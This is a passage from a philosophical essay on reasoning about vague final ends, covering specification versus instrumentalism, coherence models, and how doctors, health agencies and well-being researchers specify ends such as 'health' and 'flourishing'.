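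People rarely go through all this, so they can be wrong about their own ends, and finding out what those ends are can be hard work. Fehige is even willing to call this work reasoning about final ends, in the sense of "detecting rather than generating or eliminating" them. He calls the resulting position "moderate instrumentalism".

Fehige applies it to an example of Richardson's. A politician plans to impress voters by being seen to help the homeless. As he thinks about the plan, he comes to see how appalling their condition is, and the idea of using them for his campaign disgusts him. By the end he wants to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says the politician has adopted a new final end by deliberating, while Fehige says he has discovered what his ends were.

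Fehige supports this by asking in what sense a person ever wanted something if he would stop wanting it as soon as he grasped what it was. A man who longs to keep a tiger cub until he pictures the grown animal in his flat probably never wanted to keep a tiger. The same account fits the teacher quite well. She had wondered about her father's village all her life, and if someone had suggested it to her in June, she might have been delighted. Her story is consistent with the telephone call having merely revealed what she already wanted.

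The account is less convincing when there may be no settled want to reveal. Suppose the man with gout cares most about his health in the morning and about drinking with friends in the evening, and is sober and undistracted both times he thinks about it. Fehige can say that the man has both desires, but then detecting them leaves the man with the conflict he began with. Or Fehige can say that only one of these times is the "cool hour" that counts. He allows that we may adjust the details of his definition to suit the part that desires play in rationality. But choosing the hour on those grounds means deciding when people reflect best on their ends, which looks like a standard for reasoning about ends placed inside the definition of an end. Fehige replies to a version of this objection that full representation only detects desires and does not shape them, but this reply is sufficient only if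 there is one answer to detect.

### Two cellists

Suppose two cellists retire from the same orchestra with equal pensions and perhaps ten more years of good playing. Each wants music to remain important in her life. Each could teach beginners at the local school or join a string quartet, but not both, because the hours clash. They know the same facts, including how the pupils would progress and how well the quartet would get on. One decides that, for her, a life in music now consists in passing it on, and the other decides that it consists in playing the pieces she never got to play in an orchestra. Each understands the other's reasons and does not think her mistaken.

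If both cellists were looking for a fact about the end they share, at least one of them would have to be wrong. Fehige can reply that they were looking for facts about themselves. He says that when people fully represent the same thing, some may rationally lose interest in it and others may not. On this view, the cellists wanted different things all along and happened to describe them in the same words, so their ends were unknown to them rather than vague.

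That may well be true of many pairs of people. To test Fehige's view, we have to suppose that the cellists are also disposed to feel the same things. Perhaps each would be equally pleased by either prospect, in which case full representation reveals a tie. But what a cellist would feel may also depend on which memory she starts from. If she first remembers the woman who taught her, an afternoon of quartets may seem a little self-indulgent. If she first remembers a slow movement that she has played only once, an afternoon of beginners' scales may seem a waste of her last good years. In either case, she ends up representing both prospects soberly and fully. Two cellists with the same dispositions could then reach different conclusions because they started from different memories, and neither would have discovered what she had wanted all along.

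Schmidtz's account of how people acquire ends makes this more plausible. He thinks we develop criteria for choosing between ends partly by choosing some, and that we cannot discover those criteria by reflection at the outset because "in the beginning, there is only so much to know." Nobody in this debate offers evidence about how often people are in this position, but one such case is enough to show that specifying an end is not always detecting a desire.

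An instrumentalist may object that reason does not seem to govern the cellists' choices if the outcome depends on which memory came first. But choices of means can be equally open. Schmidtz describes a man who wants a car and finds that none of those on offer is clearly the best for his purposes. Eventually, going on looking would be worse for him than buying one, so he picks one. Reason still plays a part in his purchase, even though it does not determine which car he picks.

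This comparison gives specificationists only part of what they want. The buyer's reasoning narrowed the choice to a few suitable cars, and the cellists' reasoning may similarly have ruled out keeping the orchestra's accounts. But each cellist thinks her reasons favour her own choice over the other cellist's. Their case does not show whether those reasons favour it or only make it sound attractive.

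### Pursuing an end before it is definite

Wiggins wrote that there is no room for means until a person has specified the end. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, gives good reason to doubt this. He argues that nearly everything people do is the pursuit of some indeterminate end over time, and that a theory of instrumental rationality should begin with such pursuits. His theory requires people to take sufficient means to their ends and not to pursue incompatible ends.

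Suppose someone baking a cake takes a break to listen to the radio. She has not decided exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready. One more moment of radio will make no difference to the cake, so at each moment she can reasonably go on listening. But if she always does, the whipped eggs will collapse and there will be no cake. Tenenbaum thinks there is no ideal last moment at which to stop listening. Requiring her to stop at a particular moment would be gratuitous, but she has to stop at some point that leaves enough time. He concludes that a person can be irrational over an afternoon as a whole even if she is rational at every moment of it.

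A novelist faces this problem for years. She can take any given day off, but she has to write on enough days to finish. Tenenbaum calls the ability to manage this "practical judgment" and counts it as a virtue of instrumental rationality. People who have less of it rely on policies such as writing 2,000 words a week.

If Tenenbaum is right, instrumental rationality already covers the flexible pursuit of vague ends. A novelist can read, take notes and draft three chapters before she knows what kind of novel she is writing, and drafting them may be how she finds out. Wiggins overstated his point, because people can often take means to an end while they are still specifying it.

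However, Tenenbaum's theory does not explain how to specify an end. It relies on the idea of an acceptable way of achieving an end, and often the end itself supplies enough of a standard for judging this. Someone building a house knows that brick is better than straw, even if a straw house would be acceptable. The cellists have no such shared standard for a life in which music matters. Tenenbaum says he leaves the rationality of basic ends to another theory. In one of his examples, a woman devoted to singing discovers marathon running and finds she cannot pursue both without limit. She could sing a lot and run decently, run seriously and sing from time to time, or give one of them up. On his theory, she must revise her ends, but the theory is "completely neutral" about how, whereas specificationists think she can also reason about how to revise them.

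Hacker-Wright (2023), in *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, borrows much from Tenenbaum but argues that reasoning about an end is a separate ability from managing its pursuit. He uses Tenenbaum's example of a man who swims through shark-infested water to fetch a five-dollar bill. One person might stay on the beach because he prefers his life to five dollars, and another because he has grasped that a life is worth more. Hacker-Wright thinks these two people use different abilities. That is hard to establish from this case, since both stay on the beach and an instrumentalist can attribute a preference to each.

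His other example is more telling. At 31, Augustine was walking through Milan, anxious about a speech in praise of the emperor that he was going to fill with lies, when he passed a cheerful drunken beggar. It struck him that the beggar was happier, and had earned his wine by wishing people a good day, while he himself was lying to win a reputation. This thought began a longer reflection that led him to give up rhetoric. An instrumentalist will say that Augustine had always wanted to be good and found that rhetoric would not make him so, and Hacker-Wright does place that aim in the background. But he follows the philosopher Talbot Brewer in holding that Augustine did more than further specify an idea he already had, because he came to understand what a good life was partly by living a bad one. If so, the example is awkward for instrumentalists, but it also suggests that specification is only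 one of the ways people reason about ends.

### Where the two sides would give different advice

Some of these disputes are only about words. Both sides can agree that going to Galicia was part of the teacher's interesting holiday and that she had to work out that it would make a good one. Calling the trip a "means" doesn't change what she should have done or how well she reasoned. In the politician's case, Fehige and Richardson disagree about something real, namely whether he had the end all along. But as Fehige points out, they both think he should now help the homeless.

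Fehige and a specificationist would have more trouble agreeing on what to tell a cellist whose feelings about playing and teaching depend on which life she pictures first. Fehige would let her consider how many of her other desires each choice would satisfy, but suppose the two choices are equal in this respect. He could then advise her to picture both lives again and, if that did not help, to pick one before the school filled the job. A specificationist would ask her why she thinks teaching music matters more at her age than playing it, and would expect some answers to be better reasons than others. If some are, reason can help her choose in a way that Fehige's account does not allow; otherwise, she could choose just as well by tossing a coin.

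## What makes one specification better than another?

We need a standard to judge a retired cellist's reasons for now caring more about teaching music than playing it. Richardson's definition of specification doesn't provide one, because teaching beginners and playing in a quartet both specify a life in which music stays important. Philosophers have proposed at least four standards. The cellist could judge each specification by how well it fits her other ends and beliefs, by what she notices in her situation, by how living that way turns out, or by an account of what is good for people regardless of what they want.

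Suppose she is inclined to teach because she thinks it would be selfish to keep her music to herself. If the quartet plans to play in villages that rarely hear live music, this reason does not fit her own beliefs. She has better reasons to teach. Her first teacher taught her for free, she has always meant to do the same for another child, and the school has nobody else to ask. None of these would settle the matter alone, but they support one another. In *Practical coherence*, Richardson suggests that if our norms have any self-evident starting points, these are probably specific and scattered, so we have to gather their support by connecting them.

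Wiggins's situational appreciation could help her too. On a visit to the school, she might see six cellos with slack strings in a cupboard, and a girl who stays behind to ask about them. She could have listed all her ends beforehand without realising that this would matter. But another visitor might think the girl was only avoiding games, and the two could do little more than ask each other to look again. *Moral reasoning without rules* similarly objects that accounts of moral judgement relying on sensitivity to each case leave no room for argument. It proposes that new judgements must also cohere with those we have already settled.

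She could also try both. Millgram (1997) argues in *Practical induction* that people learn what matters by generalising from experience, with pleasure as a guide rather than a goal. Buckareff's review, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, gives the example of a drinker who finds one pint of Guinness after another worth drinking and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. An instrumentalist can object that the drinker has only predicted that he will enjoy the next pint, and acts on the prediction because he already wants a beer he will enjoy. Millgram replies that people who enter a new area of life have no existing desire to combine with such predictions. Buckareff is not certain that this answers the objection. An instrumentalist could suppose that everyone has a general desire for whatever they will find worthwhile, but that desire would be as vague as the wish to be happy.

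Millgram's own career is a better example than the Guinness. In the interview on practical rationality, Millgram describes going into philosophy to establish lasting results, then realising that other philosophers would only dismantle them. But Millgram found both attempting solutions and dismantling other people's rewarding. Millgram also suggests trying parts of a large aim before pursuing the whole. The cellist could give Saturday lessons for a term and stand in with the quartet for a month. However, the trial may change her, and like the young doctor choosing between the ship and the village, she might come to love whichever life she tried for longer.

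An objective account of the good would explain most clearly how she could be wrong. If a good life includes friendship and the use of one's abilities, spending her retirement alone, cataloguing scores, would be a poor specification even if it suited her other ends and she enjoyed it. But this wouldn't settle whether she should teach or play, since both offer company and use her abilities. Millgram thinks it is a mistake to look for one property that makes everything worthwhile. An objective account can avoid that mistake by listing several goods, but then she has to ask how much each counts.

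### Coherence as a seating plan

In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) offer a way to make "fits her other ends and beliefs" precise. They start with a set of elements, such as beliefs, goals and actions. Some pairs of elements fit together and others conflict, and each of these relations is a constraint with a weight. One then divides the elements into those one accepts and those one rejects. A division satisfies the constraint between two elements that fit if it accepts or rejects both, and the constraint between two that conflict if it accepts only one. The most coherent division is the one with the greatest total weight of satisfied constraints.

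Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, compares this to seating guests at a wedding, and the comparison is almost exact if there are two tables. Suppose there are four guests. Ada and Bert are old friends, so seating them together is worth 5. Bert and Carla are brother and sister, so seating them together is worth 3. Carla and Dan have just met and like each other, so seating them together is worth 2. Ada and Carla have quarrelled, so keeping them apart is worth 4.

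| First table | Second table | Constraints satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Bert | Carla, Dan | 5 + 2 + 4 | 11 |
| All four | Nobody | 5 + 3 + 2 | 10 |
| Ada | Bert, Carla, Dan | 3 + 2 + 4 | 9 |
| Ada, Bert, Dan | Carla | 5 + 4 | 9 |

The other four plans score 8 or less. No plan can score the full 14, because Bert cannot sit with both Ada and Carla if those two sit apart. The best plan separates him from his sister, although nobody started with a rule that friends matter more than siblings.

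In practical reasoning, the model's elements are actions and goals. An action fits a goal that it helps to achieve, and two actions conflict if a person can't do both, such as going to Paris and going to London at the same time. A person may give up a goal because it fits badly with the rest, so no goal has to serve as Mill's umpire. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer the charge that coherent reasons support each other in a circle by pointing out that their better methods assess all the elements together, rather than justifying each one by another in a chain.

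Finding the best division is hard. Four guests can sit at two tables in 16 ways, but 100 elements allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰ divisions. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case exactly, on an assumption most computer scientists accept. One of their approximations is guaranteed to reach at least 87.8% of the best possible total. A cruder method takes the elements one at a time, and its result can depend on their order. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people with limited attention and memory may reason somewhat like this. If so, a cellist whose choice depends on which memory comes first may not have considered all her reasons together.

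The seating plan also shows a weakness in the model. If the two groups of guests swap tables, the total stays the same. In reasoning, this means that a person could reject everything she accepted, accept everything she rejected, and be exactly as coherent as before. Thagard and Verbeurgt avoid this by giving some elements priority, without guaranteeing their acceptance. In science, these elements are the results of observation and experiment. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that it is less obvious how to justify ethical judgements in this way.

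### Harvard or Columbia?

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision theory, had to choose between staying at Columbia University and taking a job at Harvard. As Petersen tells the story, the philosopher Ernest Nagel found him pacing the halls and suggested that he apply his own theories. Raiffa replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact, he and his wife did score and weigh ten objectives. They then committed to the result in every way except formally and waited a week to see how they slept.

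Petersen invents scores for a simpler version with three objectives.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Equal weights | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Columbia wins narrowly if all three objectives count equally, wins easily if culture counts most, and loses if research counts most. Harvard leads by 2 on research and by 2 on comfort, and trails by 5 on culture. If *c* is culture's share of the total weight, Harvard wins when 2 × (1 − *c*) is greater than 5 × *c*, which is when *c* is below 2/7, or about 29%. The couple only need to know whether culture deserves more or less than that share, not how to divide the rest between research and comfort.

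Suppose a couple with these scores have twice turned down better-paid work to stay near their friends, whom Petersen counts under culture. Giving culture a large weight would fit those choices, though they may have cared more about their friends then than they do now. They might also notice that much of Columbia's 9 depends on two friends who are about to leave New York. If that reduces the 9 to 6, Harvard scores higher overall unless culture gets more than half the weight. Looking more closely at their situation has changed a score and made the exact weight matter less.

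The Raiffas' week of sleep is a small experiment of the kind Millgram recommends. Sleeping well might show that they had chosen rightly, or only that they were relieved to have chosen, so spending a week committed to each city would have been a better test. An objective account on which friendship matters more than comfort would support giving culture a larger weight. No such account is likely to fix the weight exactly, but it would only need to put it clearly above or below two sevenths.

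The couple might also reject the weighted average. If they could not bear to live anywhere that scored below 5 for culture, they would turn Harvard down whatever the weights. Petersen mentions such rules, with penalties when one value falls too low. The couple would then have to specify how their objectives combine as well as how much each one matters.

Petersen doubts that the answer is arbitrary, although mood and the framing of the question may influence it. Petersen argues that people worry over such choices because they think one combination would be better for them and don't know which, and infers that they have a further, underspecified value, such as happiness, that blends the simpler ones. The worry is weak evidence for this, because people can also worry when two options are equally good or when they suspect that there is no right answer. Petersen would let coherence settle the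 matter and calls it the ultimate "umpire", a role that Richardson did not want anything to have.

### Can coherence do this job?

Millgram, quoted by Petersen, writes that "coherence is a vague concept; we should expect it to require specification". Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition removes some of this vagueness, but only for someone who already has the elements, the constraints and their weights. Two people could describe the same cellist's ends with different weights, calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions. A rough idea of coherence can still be useful, just as people can tidy a kitchen without defining tidiness, but we cannot use it to choose between two specifications that fit about equally well.

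Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, also warns against confusing coherence with the absence of disagreement. Reflective equilibrium is the fit that Rawls sought between principles and particular judgements. Millgram compares it to a party platform that politicians adjust to keep one faction from leaving, then adjust again to keep another. Nobody would expect the result to be coherent. The cellist could likewise resolve the conflict between her ends by agreeing to one lesson and one rehearsal a month, yet have no clear idea of what music is now for in her life.

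A small change can also make a very different set the most coherent. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification*, a 2001 dissertation, argues that coherence is therefore not sufficient for rationality unless it includes some stability over time. If Ada and Carla partly reconcile, so that keeping them apart is worth 2 instead of 4, the best plan is to seat all four guests together. Moving two chairs is easy, but a cellist who changed her idea of a life in music after every such shift would never teach anyone much.

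The most serious objection is that terrible ends can be coherent. A fanatic's hatreds, friendships and daily habits may support one another better than most people's ends do. One reply is that many such ends depend on false beliefs about the people the fanatic hates, which will not fit the evidence. Another gives priority to firm judgements about particular cases. Neither reply deals with a well-informed fanatic whose firmest judgements are cruel. A defender of coherence could concede that this person specifies ends rationally and is still wicked. That seems the most honest reply, but it means a specification worth living by has to meet some other standard as well.

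Millgram suggests treating equilibrium as a signal to look for outside criticism, and perhaps tentatively adopting a critic's view. This would not convert a determined fanatic, but it might help people whose views fit together mainly because they have never had to defend them.

People can also use specification to rationalize a decision they have already made. Furlan complains that anyone with enough ingenuity can use a single-principle theory to justify any judgement. The bookshop manager might decide to write "two years" for her friend and then conclude that truthful references matter only for jobs in which a bad appointment could hurt someone. The norm could still be a good one, since people often find good reasons after they decide. It is more revealing to ask how she would react if the norm worked against her. If she would be angry to find that another shop had sent her a reference with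 false dates, she has not really adopted it.

### Cases or specified norms?

Doctors and medical ethicists have argued about much the same problem. Carson Strong, who described the infant with trisomy 18 and a gullet that does not reach the stomach, prefers to reason from cases, a method called casuistry. A doctor might ask whether this infant is more like a baby whose gullet is the only serious problem, who should clearly have the operation, or a baby who will die within hours whatever anyone does. According to Furlan, Strong thinks specification relies on casuistry to decide which principle has priority when principles conflict.

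*Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* replies that Strong's method is very similar to specification in structure and function. The infant resembles each of the other babies in many ways, and the doctor has to say which ones matter. If what matters is the chance of living long enough to benefit, the doctor can adopt the norm "operate when the child is likely to live long enough to benefit." The paper concludes that every account of applied ethics needs specification or some closely related way of picking out the relevant facts. This shows that Strong needs something like specification, but specification may still need cases, since the doctor may have seen that survival matters only by comparing the three babies.

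Paulo examines specification as a way of keeping a stable connection between the foundations of an ethical theory and the verdicts people draw from it. Paulo uses legal theory to identify some of the method's limitations and to suggest that deduction has a different role from other kinds of reasoning, such as analogy and balancing. If this is right, Strong and his critics may be describing different stages of the same process, in which comparing the babies helps the doctor find the norm and deduction then shows what the norm requires.

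A more radical objection is that nobody could finish specifying. Furlan defends the "uncodifiability thesis", on which no finite set of rules can state, in non-moral terms, which acts are kind or just. Whether a fact counts for or against an act can depend on other facts. If a joke would make everyone laugh, that is a reason to tell it at a wedding but may be a reason not to tell it at a funeral. If the possible combinations of facts are infinite, no list of exceptions will cover them. Furlan thinks that a complete specification, even if possible, would resemble the 70,000-page American tax code, and that conflicts between its rules would require still more rules. Furlan would rather cultivate judgement and perception.

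The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that there must be some pattern, or nobody could learn from examples to judge new acts right or wrong. Furlan answers that people can recognise a pattern that no rule captures, as they do with beauty in art. This seems a fair answer, since most people can recognise a friend's walk without being able to describe it. Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp instead accept that all principles are somewhat indeterminate and need judgement to apply.

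Richardson can accept this too, because he never promised complete rules. Furlan doubts that anyone who has begun specifying can find a principled place to stop. For ends, there is usually a practical place to stop. The cellist can stop once she knows how to answer the school's letter, and think again if the school later asks her to teach the violin as well. But if judgement can't be fully reduced to rules, there is probably no formula for ranking specifications either. Thagard and Verbeurgt can compute the most coherent division only after somebody has judged what conflicts with what, and how much each conflict matters.

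### Discovering an end or deciding it

Petersen is content to say that Scrooge learned something, whether he changed his final end or had wanted happiness all along. But if he had always wanted happiness, he was wrong about a question that already had an answer, whereas if he changed his end, we need one of the four standards to explain why the new end is better.

If specifying an end is a matter of discovery, the cellist can get the answer wrong however carefully she thinks, and someone else may see it before she does. If she is miserable after two years of teaching, that is evidence that she was wrong from the start.

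If specifying an end is partly a decision, there may be no correct specification for her to find. For Richardson, the deliberator settles the question. She can still make mistakes. She may overestimate how many children want lessons, overlook a promise to her sister, or tell herself that she is being generous when she is really afraid of performing. But once she has corrected such mistakes, she cannot choose wrongly between the specifications that remain. If she is miserable two years later, she might have predicted badly, or she might have changed. Either would give her a reason to decide again without showing that she had been wrong about what her end was.

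The constraint model allows for either a single best specification or several equally good ones. If one division of a cellist's ends and beliefs has the highest total, she makes a mistake by settling for another, even if nobody could do the calculation. If two divisions tie for the highest total, either will do, and one of the methods that Thagard and Verbeurgt tested breaks ties at random. When her choice depends on which memory came first, she can start again from the other memory and consider all her reasons together. Reaching the same conclusion both times gives her some evidence that her reasons favour it, while reaching different conclusions may mean that there is a tie. The model takes the weights as given, though, and doesn't show whether she discovered or decided them.

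Deciding also makes new mistakes possible. Before she chose to teach, she could have spent every Saturday with the quartet without failing at anything. Once she has promised herself and the school that her life in music will consist in teaching it, she makes a mistake by a standard she set herself if she cancels lessons whenever the quartet needs a cellist.

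## Can one party set "health" as the end and another supply only the means?

The retired cellist decides for herself what her life in music will consist of, but people often ask someone else to pursue a vague end for them. A patient asks a doctor to make her well, a parliament tells an agency to protect public health, and people now give similar instructions to AI systems. Unless a word like "health" already settles what to aim at, whoever receives the instruction has to help specify the end as well as choose the means.

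### Three definitions and two patients

The broadest well-known definition of health is in the *Constitution of the World Health Organization*, which came into force in 1948. It describes health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being", not just the absence of disease. *What is health?*, a survey of attempts to redefine the word, reports one commentator's remark that most people are unhealthy most of the time by this standard.

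Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, defends the narrower idea that health is the absence of disease, and tries to define disease without judging what is good for people. A part of the body has a function if it typically contributes to survival or reproduction, as the eye's lens does by focusing light. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its functions about as efficiently as in most people of the same age and sex, or better. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level, or a limit on function caused by something in the environment. A disease may even be good for the person who has it. Cowpox could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic, and short sight could keep a man out of the infantry.

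Huber, Knottnerus and colleagues (2011), a group of doctors and researchers, thought the WHO's definition no longer suited a world in which so many people live with chronic illness. In *How should we define health?*, they propose a third, "the ability to adapt and to self manage" in the face of social, physical and emotional challenges.

Suppose a forty-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes checks her blood sugar, injects insulin, teaches full time and swims in the sea on Sundays. For Boorse, she is not healthy, because her pancreas does not make insulin and "controlled diabetes remains a disease". For Huber and colleagues, she is a very good example of health, because she manages her condition and lives an active life. She probably doesn't meet the WHO's definition, which requires complete physical, mental and social well-being. Even a quarrel with her sister might be enough to rule her out.

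Her neighbour has nothing physically wrong with him, but since his wife died in the spring he has stopped opening his post and hardly leaves the house. He is physically healthy on Boorse's account, though he lacks complete well-being and is not adapting. So Boorse and Huber disagree about both people, in opposite directions, and further tests of the woman's blood or the man's heart would not settle which of them is healthier.

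The choice of definition affects what a health service does. *How should we define health?* points out that it determines which outcomes people measure. Extra years of survival may matter less than taking part in society, and coping better may be a more realistic aim than complete recovery. Even the newer definition had to be specified further before anyone could use it. *Definitions of positive health* reports that Huber and colleagues divided health into six dimensions, including daily functioning, quality of life and a spiritual dimension. Other researchers doubted whether a 46-item questionnaire based on these dimensions covered the right things, and a shorter one has 17 items.

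Boorse's account offers the best hope of letting one party set health as the end while another supplies only the means, because it holds that facts about human biology determine what health is. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse cannot defend this claim. One difficulty is his choice of comparison groups. A sixty-year-old man who drinks heavily may have a liver that works as well as most heavy drinkers' livers, and it is not obvious which biological fact would justify comparing it with the livers of other men his age instead.

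Even if Boorse can answer Kingma, a doctor would still not know what to aim at, since Boorse insists that calling something a disease neither implies nor follows from the judgement that anyone should treat it. He also admits that the concept is not enough once medicine aims for more than the absence of disease. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their body allows, so pursuing this "positive" health requires a decision about which goals in life are worth having. He thinks no such decision is needed below the normal level, because all treatments there share the goal of restoring normal function. That is true for a patient whom doctors can cure completely. But if a drug would shrink a tumour and damage the patient's hearing, someone has to decide which impairment she would do better to live with.

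### Moving the line for high blood pressure

Boorse concedes that the point at which a function becomes abnormally poor "can only be conventionally chosen", although he thinks the exact line rarely matters in practice because most diseases are far from it. High blood pressure, or hypertension, is a common exception. Doctors record blood pressure as two numbers, the pressure in the arteries when the heart beats and the pressure between beats. In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published a guideline that lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. Under the new guideline, a man with a reading of 134/78 has hypertension, which he would not have had under the old threshold.

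*Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* cites Muntner and colleagues' estimate, based on a representative American sample, that the change raised the share of adults with hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%. In Korea, *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes* estimates a rise from 30.4% to 49.2%, an increase of 5.6 million people.

Treatment changed much less than diagnosis. The share of American adults advised to take drugs rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%. About nine in every hundred adults therefore had high blood pressure but were advised to change how they lived rather than take drugs. The new guideline also lowered the target for people already on drugs, so the share of them whose blood pressure was still too high rose from 39.0% to 53.4% on the same readings.

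Cardiologists know more than their patients about how many strokes a lower threshold would prevent, because that is a question about causes. But to set the threshold, they also had to judge how many prevented strokes would justify telling a man who feels perfectly well that he has a chronic condition. An instrumentalist can say that they just chose a better tool for preventing strokes and heart attacks. But if the end is "fewer strokes at an acceptable burden on patients", the word "acceptable" is still vague, and facts about arteries don't make it definite.

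### Which countries are flourishing?

Measuring flourishing requires more decisions of this kind. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report the first results from 202,898 people in 22 countries, whom they plan to survey every year for five years. They define flourishing, roughly, as the extent to which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the person's surroundings. Their index covers six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People answer two questions on each domain on a scale from 0 to 10, such as whether they understand their purpose in life and how often they worry about monthly expenses. A person's score is the average of the twelve answers.

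VanderWeele and colleagues say that there is no unique way to divide up a good life. They also note that researchers disagree about whether money is a determinant of well-being or an element of it, that is, whether it is a causal means to flourishing or a constituent. They take no position, and publish the scores with and without the two financial questions.

*Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) compares three questions from the same survey. One asks how satisfied people are with life, and another asks how happy they usually feel. The third, Cantril's ladder, asks people to imagine a ladder running from their worst possible life to their best and to say which step they are on. The table gives the positions of seven of the 22 countries.

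| Country | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Happiness | Flourishing, without financial questions | Flourishing, with financial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Israel | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Sweden | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 13 |
| United States | 6 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Brazil | 12 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Egypt | 21 | 3 | 21 | 10 | 7 |
| Japan | 16 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 22 |

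VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading these orders as rankings, because people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently. Many of the gaps between countries are also tiny. When the index includes the financial questions, nine countries lie within 0.18 points. Egypt's results are harder to dismiss, because it averages 5.04 on the ladder but 7.69 for life satisfaction. A minister who wanted to learn from the most successful countries would visit Sweden or Indonesia, depending on the measure.

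Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, think life satisfaction is a better choice than the ladder. In all 22 countries, it correlates more closely than the ladder does with the other eleven questions in the flourishing index. They suggest that the ladder makes people think about money and status, and that replacing it would considerably alter the World Happiness Report, which uses it to rank countries.

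This is a good reason to prefer life satisfaction as a summary of that index, but it can't show that the index measures the right things. A government that cared more about what its citizens achieve than about how contented they are with their friendships would want different questions, and might find that a different summary works best. The measures agree about some countries. Japan does poorly on all of them, and *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* reports a correlation of 0.75 between the ladder and another flourishing index across 162 countries. But the top three countries on the ladder in that study ranked only 12th, 13th and 22nd for flourishing. A statistician asked to find out which country flourishes most would therefore first have to decide what counts as flourishing.

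### Four kinds of doctor

A doctor has an advantage over the statistician because the patient can tell the doctor what she wants. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Emanuel and Emanuel describe four ways to divide the work between doctor and patient, and apply each to a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not spread to her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide. Surgeons can remove the whole breast, or remove only the lump and follow this with radiation. Evidence at the time suggested she would live equally long either way. She could also have chemotherapy, which was hard to endure and might not help.

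The paternalistic doctor assumes that there are objective standards of what is best for the patient and that doctors can apply them without much help. He has already asked the radiation therapist to come and see her. He also recommends chemotherapy, because he thinks the possible extra years are worth a few months of hardship. That is a view about what a good outcome would be for her, and when he acts on it, he specifies the end for her.

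The informative doctor tries to leave the whole decision to the patient. She reports that about 80% of women survive ten years with either treatment, and that without radiation the cancer returns in the breast in 30% to 40% of cases. She says that studies of chemotherapy conflict, offers a place in a clinical trial and waits for instructions.

Instrumentalism recommends that one party set the end and the other supply only the means, and Emanuel and Emanuel found that American law and medical ethics had largely adopted this division of labour. A 1972 court decision, for instance, required doctors to give patients the facts they need to make their own decisions. Emanuel and Emanuel also quote several calls for "shared decision making" in which the doctor brings the facts and the patient the values, and they regard these as the informative model under another name.

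They object that the model assumes patients already have known and fixed values. People are often unsure what they want, and they can also reflect on their wants and change them. The example also suggests that the informative doctor cannot avoid doing some of the specifying. The doctor tells the woman about survival and recurrence, but not how many days of her new job she would miss. Nobody could report every consequence of a treatment, and choosing which ones to report involves a view of what matters to the patient. The woman can correct this by asking about work, if it occurs to her.

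The interpretive doctor helps the patient work out what she wants. After a long talk, he suggests that fighting the cancer matters to her, but that treatment must leave her with a healthy self-image and some good time outside hospital. He thinks these aims fit radiation but not chemotherapy, and asks whether he has understood her. His suggestion is a specification in Richardson's sense, because it describes how she wants to fight the cancer.

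Emanuel and Emanuel worry that a busy doctor may impose his own values while believing he is describing the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may let him. The danger is greater if her end is vague than if it is settled but unknown. She might recognize a wrong interpretation of a settled wish, but several interpretations of a vague one may sound right, and she may accept whichever she hears first. The doctor could reduce this risk by describing two versions of a good outcome, one with chemotherapy and one without, and asking her which is closer to what she wants.

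The deliberative doctor goes further and tries to persuade the patient that certain health-related values are worth having. She recommends the clinical trial partly because the patient would receive excellent care and partly because the patient would help other women in future, as earlier patients had helped her. Emanuel and Emanuel prefer this model. They argue that autonomy includes examining one's own values, that people already choose doctors partly for their outlook, and that everyone expects doctors to urge smokers to stop. They distinguish persuading a patient from deciding for her, and leave the final decision to her.

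Emanuel and Emanuel's best example is the smoker, because he usually wants to be healthy and smoking is bad for health on any of the three definitions. The clinical trial is a weaker example because helping future patients, though an admirable end, does not specify the woman's health, and she did not come to the hospital for advice about helping strangers. They also report the objection that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other values, and that the advice a patient gets would depend on which doctor she saw. Kant's view that people must judge for themselves what belongs to their happiness is another reason for the doctor to stop at interpreting the patient's values in such a case.

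They do accept the interpretive model for some patients. A woman of 65 with leukaemia has decided against more chemotherapy if the disease returns. It returns a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she is torn. Her doctor can estimate her chance of living until the birth. She needs to work out whether a good last few months would now mean being at home, or living to hold her grandchild, however those months are spent. He can help her with that without telling her which to prefer.

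Emanuel and Emanuel still think that the informative doctor may be what a patient needs at a walk-in clinic, and that a paternalistic one is right in an emergency. They also quote a writer who says that a doctor who can mend a broken hand should mend it, whatever anyone's values are. The patient can set the end here and the doctor can supply the means because both already know what a mended hand is.

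### Do conversations about goals change treatment?

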